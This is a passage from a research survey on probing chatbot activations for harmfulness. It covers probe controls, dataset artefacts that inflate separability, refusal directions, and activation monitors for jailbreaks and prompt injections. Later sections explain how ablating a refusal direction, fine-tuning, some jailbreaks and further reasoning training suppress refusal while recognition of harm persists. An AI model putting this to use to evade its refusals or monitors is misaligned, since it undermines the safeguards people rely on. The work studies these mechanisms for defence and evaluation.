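One solution is to attach the random labels to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at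 the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A similar control for harmfulness could give each topic, such as explosives or gardening, a random label. If a probe learned those labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score on harmful prompts might come from memorising topics. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, also asks for the probe to be compared with the best classifier built from surface differences in the text, because a probe will use any difference that separates the two sets of prompts.

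However, low selectivity does not prove that a probe's accuracy came entirely from its own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task, even though other tests had indicated that the method learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. If the activations make words easy to recognise, they also help the probe with the control task.

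Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs instead of only how well it does. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to predict them, but has to pay for describing the probe:

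description length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ).

The penalty is close to zero for a confident, correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. If a simple probe captures the pattern, the total penalty is small.

Voita and Titov's probes on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task. The description length, which reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy, was more than five times as great for the control task (470 kilobits against 85). On the word embeddings that feed into that layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but its description was also longer (267 kilobits against 163). Of the ten probe designs they tried on these embeddings, eight had higher accuracy on the control task, but all ten had a shorter description for parts of speech.

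They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones. A probe on the first random layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained layer. The random layer had learned nothing, so its high score is not evidence of what training had taught the model to represent. The two layers differed more clearly in description length, which was 273 kilobits for the random layer and 209 for the trained one. Researchers could run the same check on harmfulness by randomizing the weights in a chatbot's upper layers and measuring how much separation remains.

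Description length could also help when AUROC is already near its maximum. In one version of the method, the researcher trains the probe on increasingly large portions of the data and adds up its prediction loss on each new portion. A harmfulness probe might reach 99% on two chatbots but need 50 examples for the first and 2,000 for the second. The first chatbot would then have the shorter description length and the more regular representation of harmfulness.

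### Almost every model contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the critique further. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be a text, f(S) the activations it produces and T the label. Processing a text cannot add information about its label, so

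I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Now assume that different texts always produce different activations. Someone could then in principle work back from the activations to the text, which is another processing step and so cannot add information either. This gives the inequality in the other direction, and therefore

I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S).

The activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. A strong enough probe could recover anything computable from the prompt, including whether the request is harmful, so its success would reflect the language in the prompt rather than a property of the model. The probe would work as well on an unsafe model as on a safe one, and as well on a model with random weights, provided that model kept different prompts distinct.

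This also weakens the argument that a safe model has to separate harmful from harmless prompts, which is based on the total variation distance between their activations. If no two prompts share the same activations, that distance equals the distance between the two sets of prompts, which is 1 if no prompt belongs to both. The requirement is correct, but nearly every model meets it. Since these models all contain the information needed to tell the prompts apart, differences in their linear separability must concern how easily a simple probe can extract it.

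Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction could be worth studying, but they leave it to others to define. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they argue that penalising a probe for memorising makes no sense if the goal is to estimate how much information a representation contains, and that researchers with that goal should use the most accurate probe they can find. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the dispute by showing that changing the labels and changing the representations are equivalent controls as long as both are random. A powerful probe is right for measuring total information, but testing whether a flat boundary separates harmful prompts requires a probe restricted to flat boundaries.

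Their experiments also suggest how much a simple baseline of fixed word vectors can achieve. They compared these vectors with multilingual BERT, a language model that takes context into account, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages, and the gain was below 9% in each. In a harder task about grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most about 12%.

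### Information a model never needed

A model may also encode a property that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models trained on it. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many pairs from the full dataset, where tense varied.

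They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense. For one model, a recurrent network that averages its internal states, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% when it had been useful. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers kept the key words in the probe's test sentences out of its training sentences, so memorised words cannot explain the result. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural showed a similar pattern.

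Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In a related experiment on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors lowered the same network's tense score from 82.48% to 61.40%. Even with random vectors, probes did better than guessing, and they did about equally well whether or not tense could have helped with the task.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a network to judge whether two letter strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the right answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. When they made the network's representations smaller, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task held steady. Networks with spare capacity seem more likely to keep information they don't need, and large chatbots have plenty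 of spare capacity.

These results show that a model can encode a property its task does not require, but the model might still use that property. For example, a model trained only on past-tense sentences might change its answers if the tense changed, because nothing in its training discouraged that. The networks were small by current standards, and the probes had a hidden layer, so they could detect information that was not linearly separable. The experiments therefore do not show directly that unneeded information becomes linearly separable in a large chatbot.

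Evidence is mixed on whether models use the information that probes decode. Belinkov's review describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, suggesting that the model used the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that removing a property from the activations did not always make the model's predictions much worse, even when a probe could decode that property accurately. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction cannot establish whether the model needs the information.

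### A model with two features

A toy example shows how a property can be perfectly decodable and still have no effect on refusal. Suppose each prompt produces an activation with two entries, t and r. The entry t is +1 when the prompt's topic is harmful and −1 when it is harmless. The entry r controls refusal, and the model refuses whenever r is above zero. On ordinary prompts r equals t, so the model refuses all harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

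A probe that reads only t has an AUROC of 1.0. Suppose a jailbreak changes r from +1 to −1 on every harmful prompt and leaves t unchanged. The model then complies with all of them, and the probe's AUROC is still 1.0. If an attacker instead changed t and left r unchanged, the probe would fail but the model would still refuse.

Ordinary prompts don't show which entry matters. Since t and r always agree on them, a boundary based on t, on r or on any positive mixture of the two classifies every prompt correctly. The average harmful and harmless activations differ by (2, 2), so steering along that difference changes both entries. This would change the model's refusals even though one of the two entries has no effect on them.

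With some noise, the same model shows what can go wrong when developers rank models by separation. Let t and r vary independently within each class, with standard deviation σ. Call the gap between the harmful and harmless means Δₜ for the first entry and Δᵣ for the second. Then

Bhattacharyya distance = (Δₜ² + Δᵣ²)/(8σ²).

Suppose that an attack lowers r by 3σ on harmful prompts.

| Model | Δₜ | Δᵣ | Bhattacharyya distance | Attack success before the shift | Attack success after the shift |
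|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4σ | 4σ | 4 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Wider topic gap | 12σ | 4σ | 20 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Wider refusal gap | 4σ | 8σ | 10 | 0.003% | 16% |

Tripling the topic gap multiplies the distance by five but does not make the model safer. The model with the wider refusal gap has half that distance but resists the attack much better, so a developer who chose by distance would pick the less robust model. But if safety training usually widened both gaps, distance would correlate with robustness across most models. This could produce correlations like those Haldar and colleagues found, along with exceptions to them.

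The toy model proves only that this is possible. In a real model, a later layer might compute r from t. The topic entry would then affect refusals, and a wider topic gap might well help.

### What a linear probe can still show

Defenders of linear probes can accept all of this and point out that a flat boundary is a special case because a model can compute it easily. A typical neuron in a language model computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function. A linear probe computes its score the same way, apart from that last function and a rescaling that most models apply first. If a linear probe separates harmful from harmless prompts on held-out data, a single neuron in the next layer could do so too. Pimentel and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the information in an activation is this easy to extract, and extracting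 it may take an enormous calculation.

Linear separability therefore shows that later layers could easily read the information. This matters for safety if one of them does read it and the result affects refusal. There is some evidence that models tend to use what is easy to extract. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that a model's predictions were more often consistent with a property when that property was easier to extract, as measured by description length. But he also cites Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who found a mismatch between the features that probes read well and those that mattered for fine-tuning.

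Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that good controls allow relative claims about how extractable a property is. A researcher might reasonably say that, at a given layer and with the same kind of probe, the difference between two sets of prompts is easier to read from one chatbot's activations than from another's. To say that the first chatbot relies on the difference more, the researcher would have to intervene on its activations.

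A measurement that helps predict behaviour within one model may not work for comparing different models. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied snapshots of a one-layer network learning arithmetic. Fifteen measurements of each snapshot's weights, activations and gradients helped predict how its response to a change in training would differ from those of other snapshots in the same run. When Truong used the measurements to match snapshots across independent runs, they appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. A network this simple is only an analogy for chatbots.

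A monitor that reads activations and blocks harmful requests avoids much of the critique, because the monitor itself uses the information, whether or not the model does. In the toy model, a monitor that reads t catches every harmful prompt that the jailbreak gets past the refusal mechanism. A monitor still has to work on the prompts attackers write, which may differ from those in the probe's test set.

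Researchers disagree about how to interpret a failed probe. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, while Braun calls it weak evidence because it shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. For a safety audit, Braun's caution seems right. A chatbot might represent harmfulness at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, and still refuse reliably. Failure of linear probes at every layer and token, including the last layer just before the reply, would be much more worrying, because the model produces the first word of its reply from a linear readout of that layer.

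## How wording and pretraining can produce a clean separation

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts on held-out data has detected a real difference between the two sets, but not necessarily harmfulness. Most studies take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the collections differ in other ways too. Studies often pair AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts typically don't, so punctuation alone separates them almost perfectly. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, scored prompts from the same two sources by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.688.

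### What probes learn from common test sets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far such differences explain the success of harmfulness probes. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on each model's last-layer activations at the last token. This type of classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Accuracy was consistently above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

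They then trained each probe on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on three other datasets. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The table lists three of the 14 probes and the percentage of prompts each labelled correctly.

| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
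|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The Qwen2.5-14B probe in the last row was the best of the 14 on both harmful datasets, but it missed more than half of the prompts in each.

Classifiers based on simple word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original task. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word or short phrase as a separate piece of evidence. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate.

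To find out which cues the probes used, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites in a different sentence form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned to associate a certain way of phrasing instructions with harm.

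However, GPT-4o's instructions for the rewrites were to use substitutes that resembled the original words in sound or form, and they included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model might treat such a phrase as a misspelling of the original, and some of the false alarms would then come from recognizing harm as well as sentence form.

Individual words mattered too. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, but this figure depends heavily on the probe and its cutoff. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) also trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, but used a difference of means and set the cutoff so that about 95% of AdvBench prompts exceeded it. These probes flagged at most 1.2%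 of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Do these failures mean that models lack a concept of harm?

Wang and colleagues' experiments show what a probe learned from a particular contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. If phrasing and harmfulness both predict the label in training, a probe can rely on phrasing even when the model also represents harmfulness. The researchers also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes don't detect this. But they asked only about prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a model that judged by wording could have done well on those too. The harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

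Schwarz's study gives more direct evidence because it retrained the probes on matched pairs of requests. Each of its 450 pairs had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in similar language. For example, one might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The AUROC of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. New probes trained on matched pairs and tested on unseen pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models Schwarz tried. The activations therefore contained a distinction that the first probes had mostly missed.

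Matching did not remove every surface cue. A word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955, so some of the improvement may have come from new vocabulary cues. The results without retraining are harder to explain by words alone. Word-count and character-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, while even the worst activation probe still reached 0.701.

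### A bad cutoff or a bad ranking

Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which a shift in scores can sharply reduce without changing how the prompts rank. Their 0.0% accuracy for Gemma-3-27B means that every HarmBench prompt scored below the cutoff, but those prompts might still have scored higher than most harmless ones.

The published figures do put limits on the ranking. Suppose that, at some cutoff, a probe flags a share T of the harmful prompts and a share F of the harmless ones. Its AUROC must then satisfy

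T(1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − F(1 − T).

The Gemma probe flagged no HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of Dolly prompts, so T is 0 and F is 0.102. Its AUROC on these two datasets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898. The probe scored a tenth of the harmless prompts higher than every harmful one, but it could still have ranked most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four base models on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, another dataset with harmless prompts that sound harmful. A cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. AUROC fell less, from 0.88–0.93 on unseen types of XSTest prompt to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. Much of the drop in detection therefore came from the cutoff, but the probes were also worse at ranking harmful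 prompts above harmless ones.

In Schwarz's experiment, the scores moved the other way. The old cutoffs caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set but also blocked 69% to 99% of their harmless counterparts. Choosing new cutoffs from other matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the ranking on prompts with misleading wording, including harmful requests with a respectable-sounding justification and harmless ones with a violent word inserted. They compared linear probes, which read activations from 15 chatbots at the end of the user's request, with classifiers that saw only the text. One classifier used word counts, and another used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate and much smaller language model produces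 to summarise a text's meaning. All of them had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on prompts like those in training. On the prompts with misleading wording, the median AUROC was 0.809 for the linear probe, 0.794 for the sentence embeddings and 0.75 for word counts.

The embedding model is not a chatbot and does not refuse requests. If its vectors separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as a chatbot's activations do, a good separation score is weak evidence that safety training has worked. The chatbots' activations had a clear advantage in one case, when harmful requests came with a persuasive justification. There, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, but this gap required 2,000 training examples of each class.

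### Testing on whole datasets the probe has never seen

A random split between training and test prompts can hide these problems, because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions meant to hijack a model, often hidden in material such as an email).

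In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides the pooled prompts at random, so each dataset contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, ordinary cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

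Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could infer the label by identifying the dataset. A linear classifier identified the source dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy. But this shortcut cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on unseen data across five datasets with a more even mix of the two classes.

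Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other. None of the seven standard remedies in the study closed the gap.

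Even so, the probes were useful. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged by the Llama probe, tested on unseen datasets with a strict cutoff, and by two classifiers that read only text. LlamaGuard detects unsafe content, and PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreaks and injections.

| Prompts | Probe | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7 | 97.4 | 36.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5 | 28.9 | 48.5 |
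| Indirect prompt injections | 53.1 | 27.4 | 37.3 |
| Harmless prompts | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

At a similar rate of false alarms, the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections as LlamaGuard. PromptGuard 2 raised far fewer false alarms, so its detection rates are not directly comparable. LlamaGuard was much better at catching plain harmful requests, which most studies of separability use.

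### Separation in an untrained network

If wording alone can separate the prompts, some separation should appear in an untrained network. In an exploratory report on an online forum, researchers looked for this in 39 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from random initialisation to the finished chatbot. For each snapshot, they computed difference-of-means directions between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompts. These directions already separated the prompts with very high AUROC near random initialisation.

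This is less strange than it sounds. An untrained network assigns a random vector to each token. Suppose that the activation h for a prompt is roughly the average of its n token vectors, e₁ to eₙ. The probe's score is then

w·h = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·eₙ)/n.

Each token adds a fixed amount to the probe's score wherever it appears, so the probe works like a word-count classifier. Random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the probe can score each word almost independently. A difference-of-means probe gives positive scores to words that are more common in harmful prompts.

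The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts to avoid the vocabulary of the training prompts. AUROC at the early snapshots fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but for violence and privacy violations it stayed close to its maximum even at initialisation. Since the network had learned nothing at that point, the rewriting must have left other surface cues in place.

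Another test of the directions used Wang and colleagues' rewrites, which give each harmful prompt a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure. On these pairs, the untrained network was close to chance and AUROC tended to rise over training, as we would expect if the model gradually learned to represent the content. This result also suggests that a probe may label a harmless rewrite harmful and still score it below the original, although the two studies used different probes. The OLMo results come from a single model.

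Balani and Panda's results also suggest that telling similar prompts apart takes more than word recognition. In the 32-layer Aya-Expanse-8B, the contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca was easiest to detect at layer 3, while the harder contrast within XSTest was easiest to detect at layer 20. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. In English, switching from the easy contrast to the hard one lowered AUROC by at most 0.003 in either of their two models. In Telugu, Swahili and Amharic, for which models usually have much less training text, it lowered AUROC by 0.17 to 0.42. Translation quality does not seem to explain the whole drop, because AUROC fell far more in Telugu than in Vietnamese even though the translations were about equally accurate. But Telugu also needs many more tokens per word, and nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

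### Decodable and dominant distinctions

Pretraining seems to produce some separation beyond what vocabulary explains. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes for base models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. Yet Haldar and colleagues describe base models' harmful and harmless clusters as overlapping, and the two can look mixed on a two-dimensional plot.

These findings are compatible because such a plot leaves out nearly all of the activation. A common method, principal component analysis, plots activations along the two axes on which they vary most, and those axes may reflect length, topic or format. Harmfulness can be decodable without being dominant, that is, without accounting for a large share of the variance.

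Suppose that activations vary along three axes. Two have nothing to do with harm and have standard deviations of 10σ, so each has a variance of 100σ². On the third, harmful and harmless prompts each have a standard deviation of σ and their means are Δ apart. With equal numbers of each, the variance along that axis is

σ² + Δ²/4.

If the gap Δ between the clusters is 4σ, the variance along the third axis is 5σ², or about 2.4% of the total. The two-dimensional plot leaves this axis out and shows the clusters completely mixed, although a probe along it has an AUROC of 0.998. If training then widens the gap to 24σ, the variance along the third axis rises to 145σ², and it becomes the main axis of the plot. The plot now shows two clean clusters, although the probe's AUROC has risen by only 0.002.

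Llorente-Saguer's measurements are consistent with this explanation. In 12 small models, including base models, chatbots and chatbots with their refusal mechanism removed, a fitted harm direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982. The direction was nearly perpendicular (about 82 degrees) to the main axis of variation among harmless prompts. Scoring prompts by that main axis gave an AUROC of only 0.665.

Safety training may therefore enlarge an existing distinction instead of creating one. In Tsatsos's study, probes trained on the instruction-tuned models had an AUROC only 0.016 to 0.052 higher than those trained on the corresponding base models. Distance can increase much more. Haldar, Mei and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that training raised the Bhattacharyya distance as much as sevenfold. However, the base model's distance already corresponded to an AUROC above 0.999, assuming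 the clusters are bell curves with equal spread. This explanation is inferred from separate studies with different models and prompts. A direct test would measure held-out AUROC and the share of variance along the harm direction in the same models before and after safety training.

A distinction that accounts for more of the variance in a model's representations is not necessarily more important to its output. In the experiments in *Representation biases* (2025), an easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in a network's last hidden layer and a harder one for only about 5%, although the network performed the same kind of classification on both. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes such differences partly to the order in which a network learns features. If the same holds for chatbots, alarming vocabulary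 could account for much more of the variance than a judgement about what the user is asking for, even if refusals depend on both.

### Controls for a separability score

The simplest control is a word-count classifier trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used this kind of baseline to check seven public benchmarks for detecting compliance, and classed four as "lexically degenerate". Text baselines can differ in score, so more than one is worth trying. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.679 from single words but 0.728 from short sequences of characters. Sentence embeddings are a stronger baseline because they capture some of the meaning as well as the words.

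Harmless test prompts should match the harmful ones in topic, phrasing, length and punctuation. Researchers should then rerun the word-count classifier on the matched set, because careful matching can still leave strong cues in the vocabulary, as it did in Schwarz's pairs.

The test should also include harmful and harmless prompts from datasets not used in training. AUROC can't be calculated on a dataset with only one class, such as HarmBench. Results also depend on how a single dataset is split. Balani and Panda divided XSTest's English prompts into five groups for cross-validation and got an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt together with their unsafe counterparts and got 0.88 to 0.93. The models also differed, but a probe has an easier task when it has already seen similar prompts with the same alarming words.

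Researchers should report AUROC alongside error rates at a cutoff chosen in advance. Two of Llorente-Saguer's methods had nearly identical mean AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% they detected 80% and 71% of harmful prompts.

Finally, researchers should run the same probe procedure on an untrained copy of the network and on the base model. Separation in the untrained copy comes from the text and the network's architecture. Any increase in the base model reflects pretraining. Only the further increase in the aligned model could come from safety training, and general instruction training may account for some of it. Suppose the probe scores 0.98 on one chatbot and 0.97 on its base model, while it scores 0.95 on another chatbot and 0.85 on its base model. The first chatbot has the cleaner split, but separation rose more after pretraining in the second, by 0.10 compared with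 0.01.

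## The case that safety depends on linking recognition to refusal

A probe that passed all of these controls would show that a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model might still comply with the harmful ones. The third view of separability therefore treats recognising harm and refusing to help as two steps. Clean separation makes a model safer only if refusal depends on recognition.

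Some arithmetic shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose that, under some attack, a model recognises a harmful request with probability a. It refuses with probability b if it has recognised the harm and with probability c if it hasn't. Its refusal rate is then

ab + (1 − a)c.

Separability is at best a measure of how often a model recognizes harmful requests (a). If a model recognizes 99% of them, refuses 50% of those it recognizes (b) and refuses 2% of the rest (c), it refuses about half of all harmful requests. Perfect recognition would raise that by only half a percentage point, while raising b to 90% would bring the refusal rate to 89%. Each extra percentage point of recognition adds b − c points of refusal, so better recognition adds few refusals when the model rarely refuses the requests it recognizes.

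### The refusal direction

Researchers located refusal inside models before they had separated it from recognition of harm. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. According to *HARC*, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

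After ablation, every prompt scores zero along the refusal direction, so that direction no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Other directions may still separate them, so a probe could still detect harmful prompts in a model that has stopped refusing them.

These experiments show that the direction affects behaviour, but a difference between averages can mix harmfulness with the decision to refuse, as in the toy model with two features. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, instead compares refused prompts with non-refused ones. That comparison fits the name better, although the refused prompts will usually also be more harmful.

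Describing refusal as a single direction also seems to be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering along them had much the same effect on behaviour, but several components of refusal remained after ablation.

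### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognition from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. Both tokens come late enough to reflect the entire instruction. But the researchers had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at the markers.

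To find out what each token encodes, they needed prompts for which harmfulness and refusal did not match, so they collected plain harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether each activation lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model had accepted lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Among the positions Zhao and colleagues checked near the end of the prompt, only the last instruction token grouped both the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless ones by harmfulness in every model.

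Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. If alarming words caused the refusals here, a representation based only on vocabulary would have put the refused harmless requests on the harmful side.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the pattern at the last prompt token. The model might still sort requests by harmfulness there but misclassify the ones it handles wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering.

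Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct but somewhat related.

Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. Changing the harmfulness signal therefore changed what the models did, which partly answers the objection that models may never use the information a probe decodes. The small overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions makes it less likely that the intervention worked simply by adding the refusal direction. At a cosine of 0.1, ten units along the harmfulness direction add only one unit along the refusal direction. Later layers probably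 turn some of the harmfulness signal into refusal, at least on ordinary prompts.

### The reply-inversion task

Since both directions can produce refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. They described a user's request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A model that recognises harm should therefore answer with an agreeable word, while a word typical of refusal means that the request is harmless.

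| Request | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

A signal for harmfulness explains both effects of adding the harmfulness direction. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary harmless requests, which a push towards agreement would not do. It also changed "No" to "Certainly", which a push towards refusal words alone would not do.

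The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding this direction did not change the model's judgement, because the model generally kept answering "No" about harmless requests. But the direction also changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". If it pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, an unchanged "No" about the cake is little evidence about the model's judgement. The task shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that refusal steering leaves recognition intact.

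In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader made the related point that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the paper's authors replied that the refusal direction seems to work shallowly, by drawing out words the model has learned to use when refusing. The author added that when the model was not told to choose between two words, steering gave mixed results, and the model sometimes ignored the question and declined to help.

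### When recognition does not lead to refusal

The same measurements suggest how some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts by which cluster they fell in at each token. The refusal signal was low overall, but for some kinds of jailbreak the harmfulness signal stayed high enough to keep the prompts on the harmful side of a boundary at the last instruction token. The model complied with them anyway. For other kinds the harmfulness signal fell too, so a broken link between recognition and refusal cannot explain every jailbreak.

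Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful prompts while leaving them separable from harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, they found minimal impact on the models' internal judgement of harmfulness.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On 313 harmful requests, the original chat models had attack success rates below 5%. Versions with further training in subjects such as mathematics and coding had rates of 60% to 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. Yet these versions labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when the researchers asked. (All the requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

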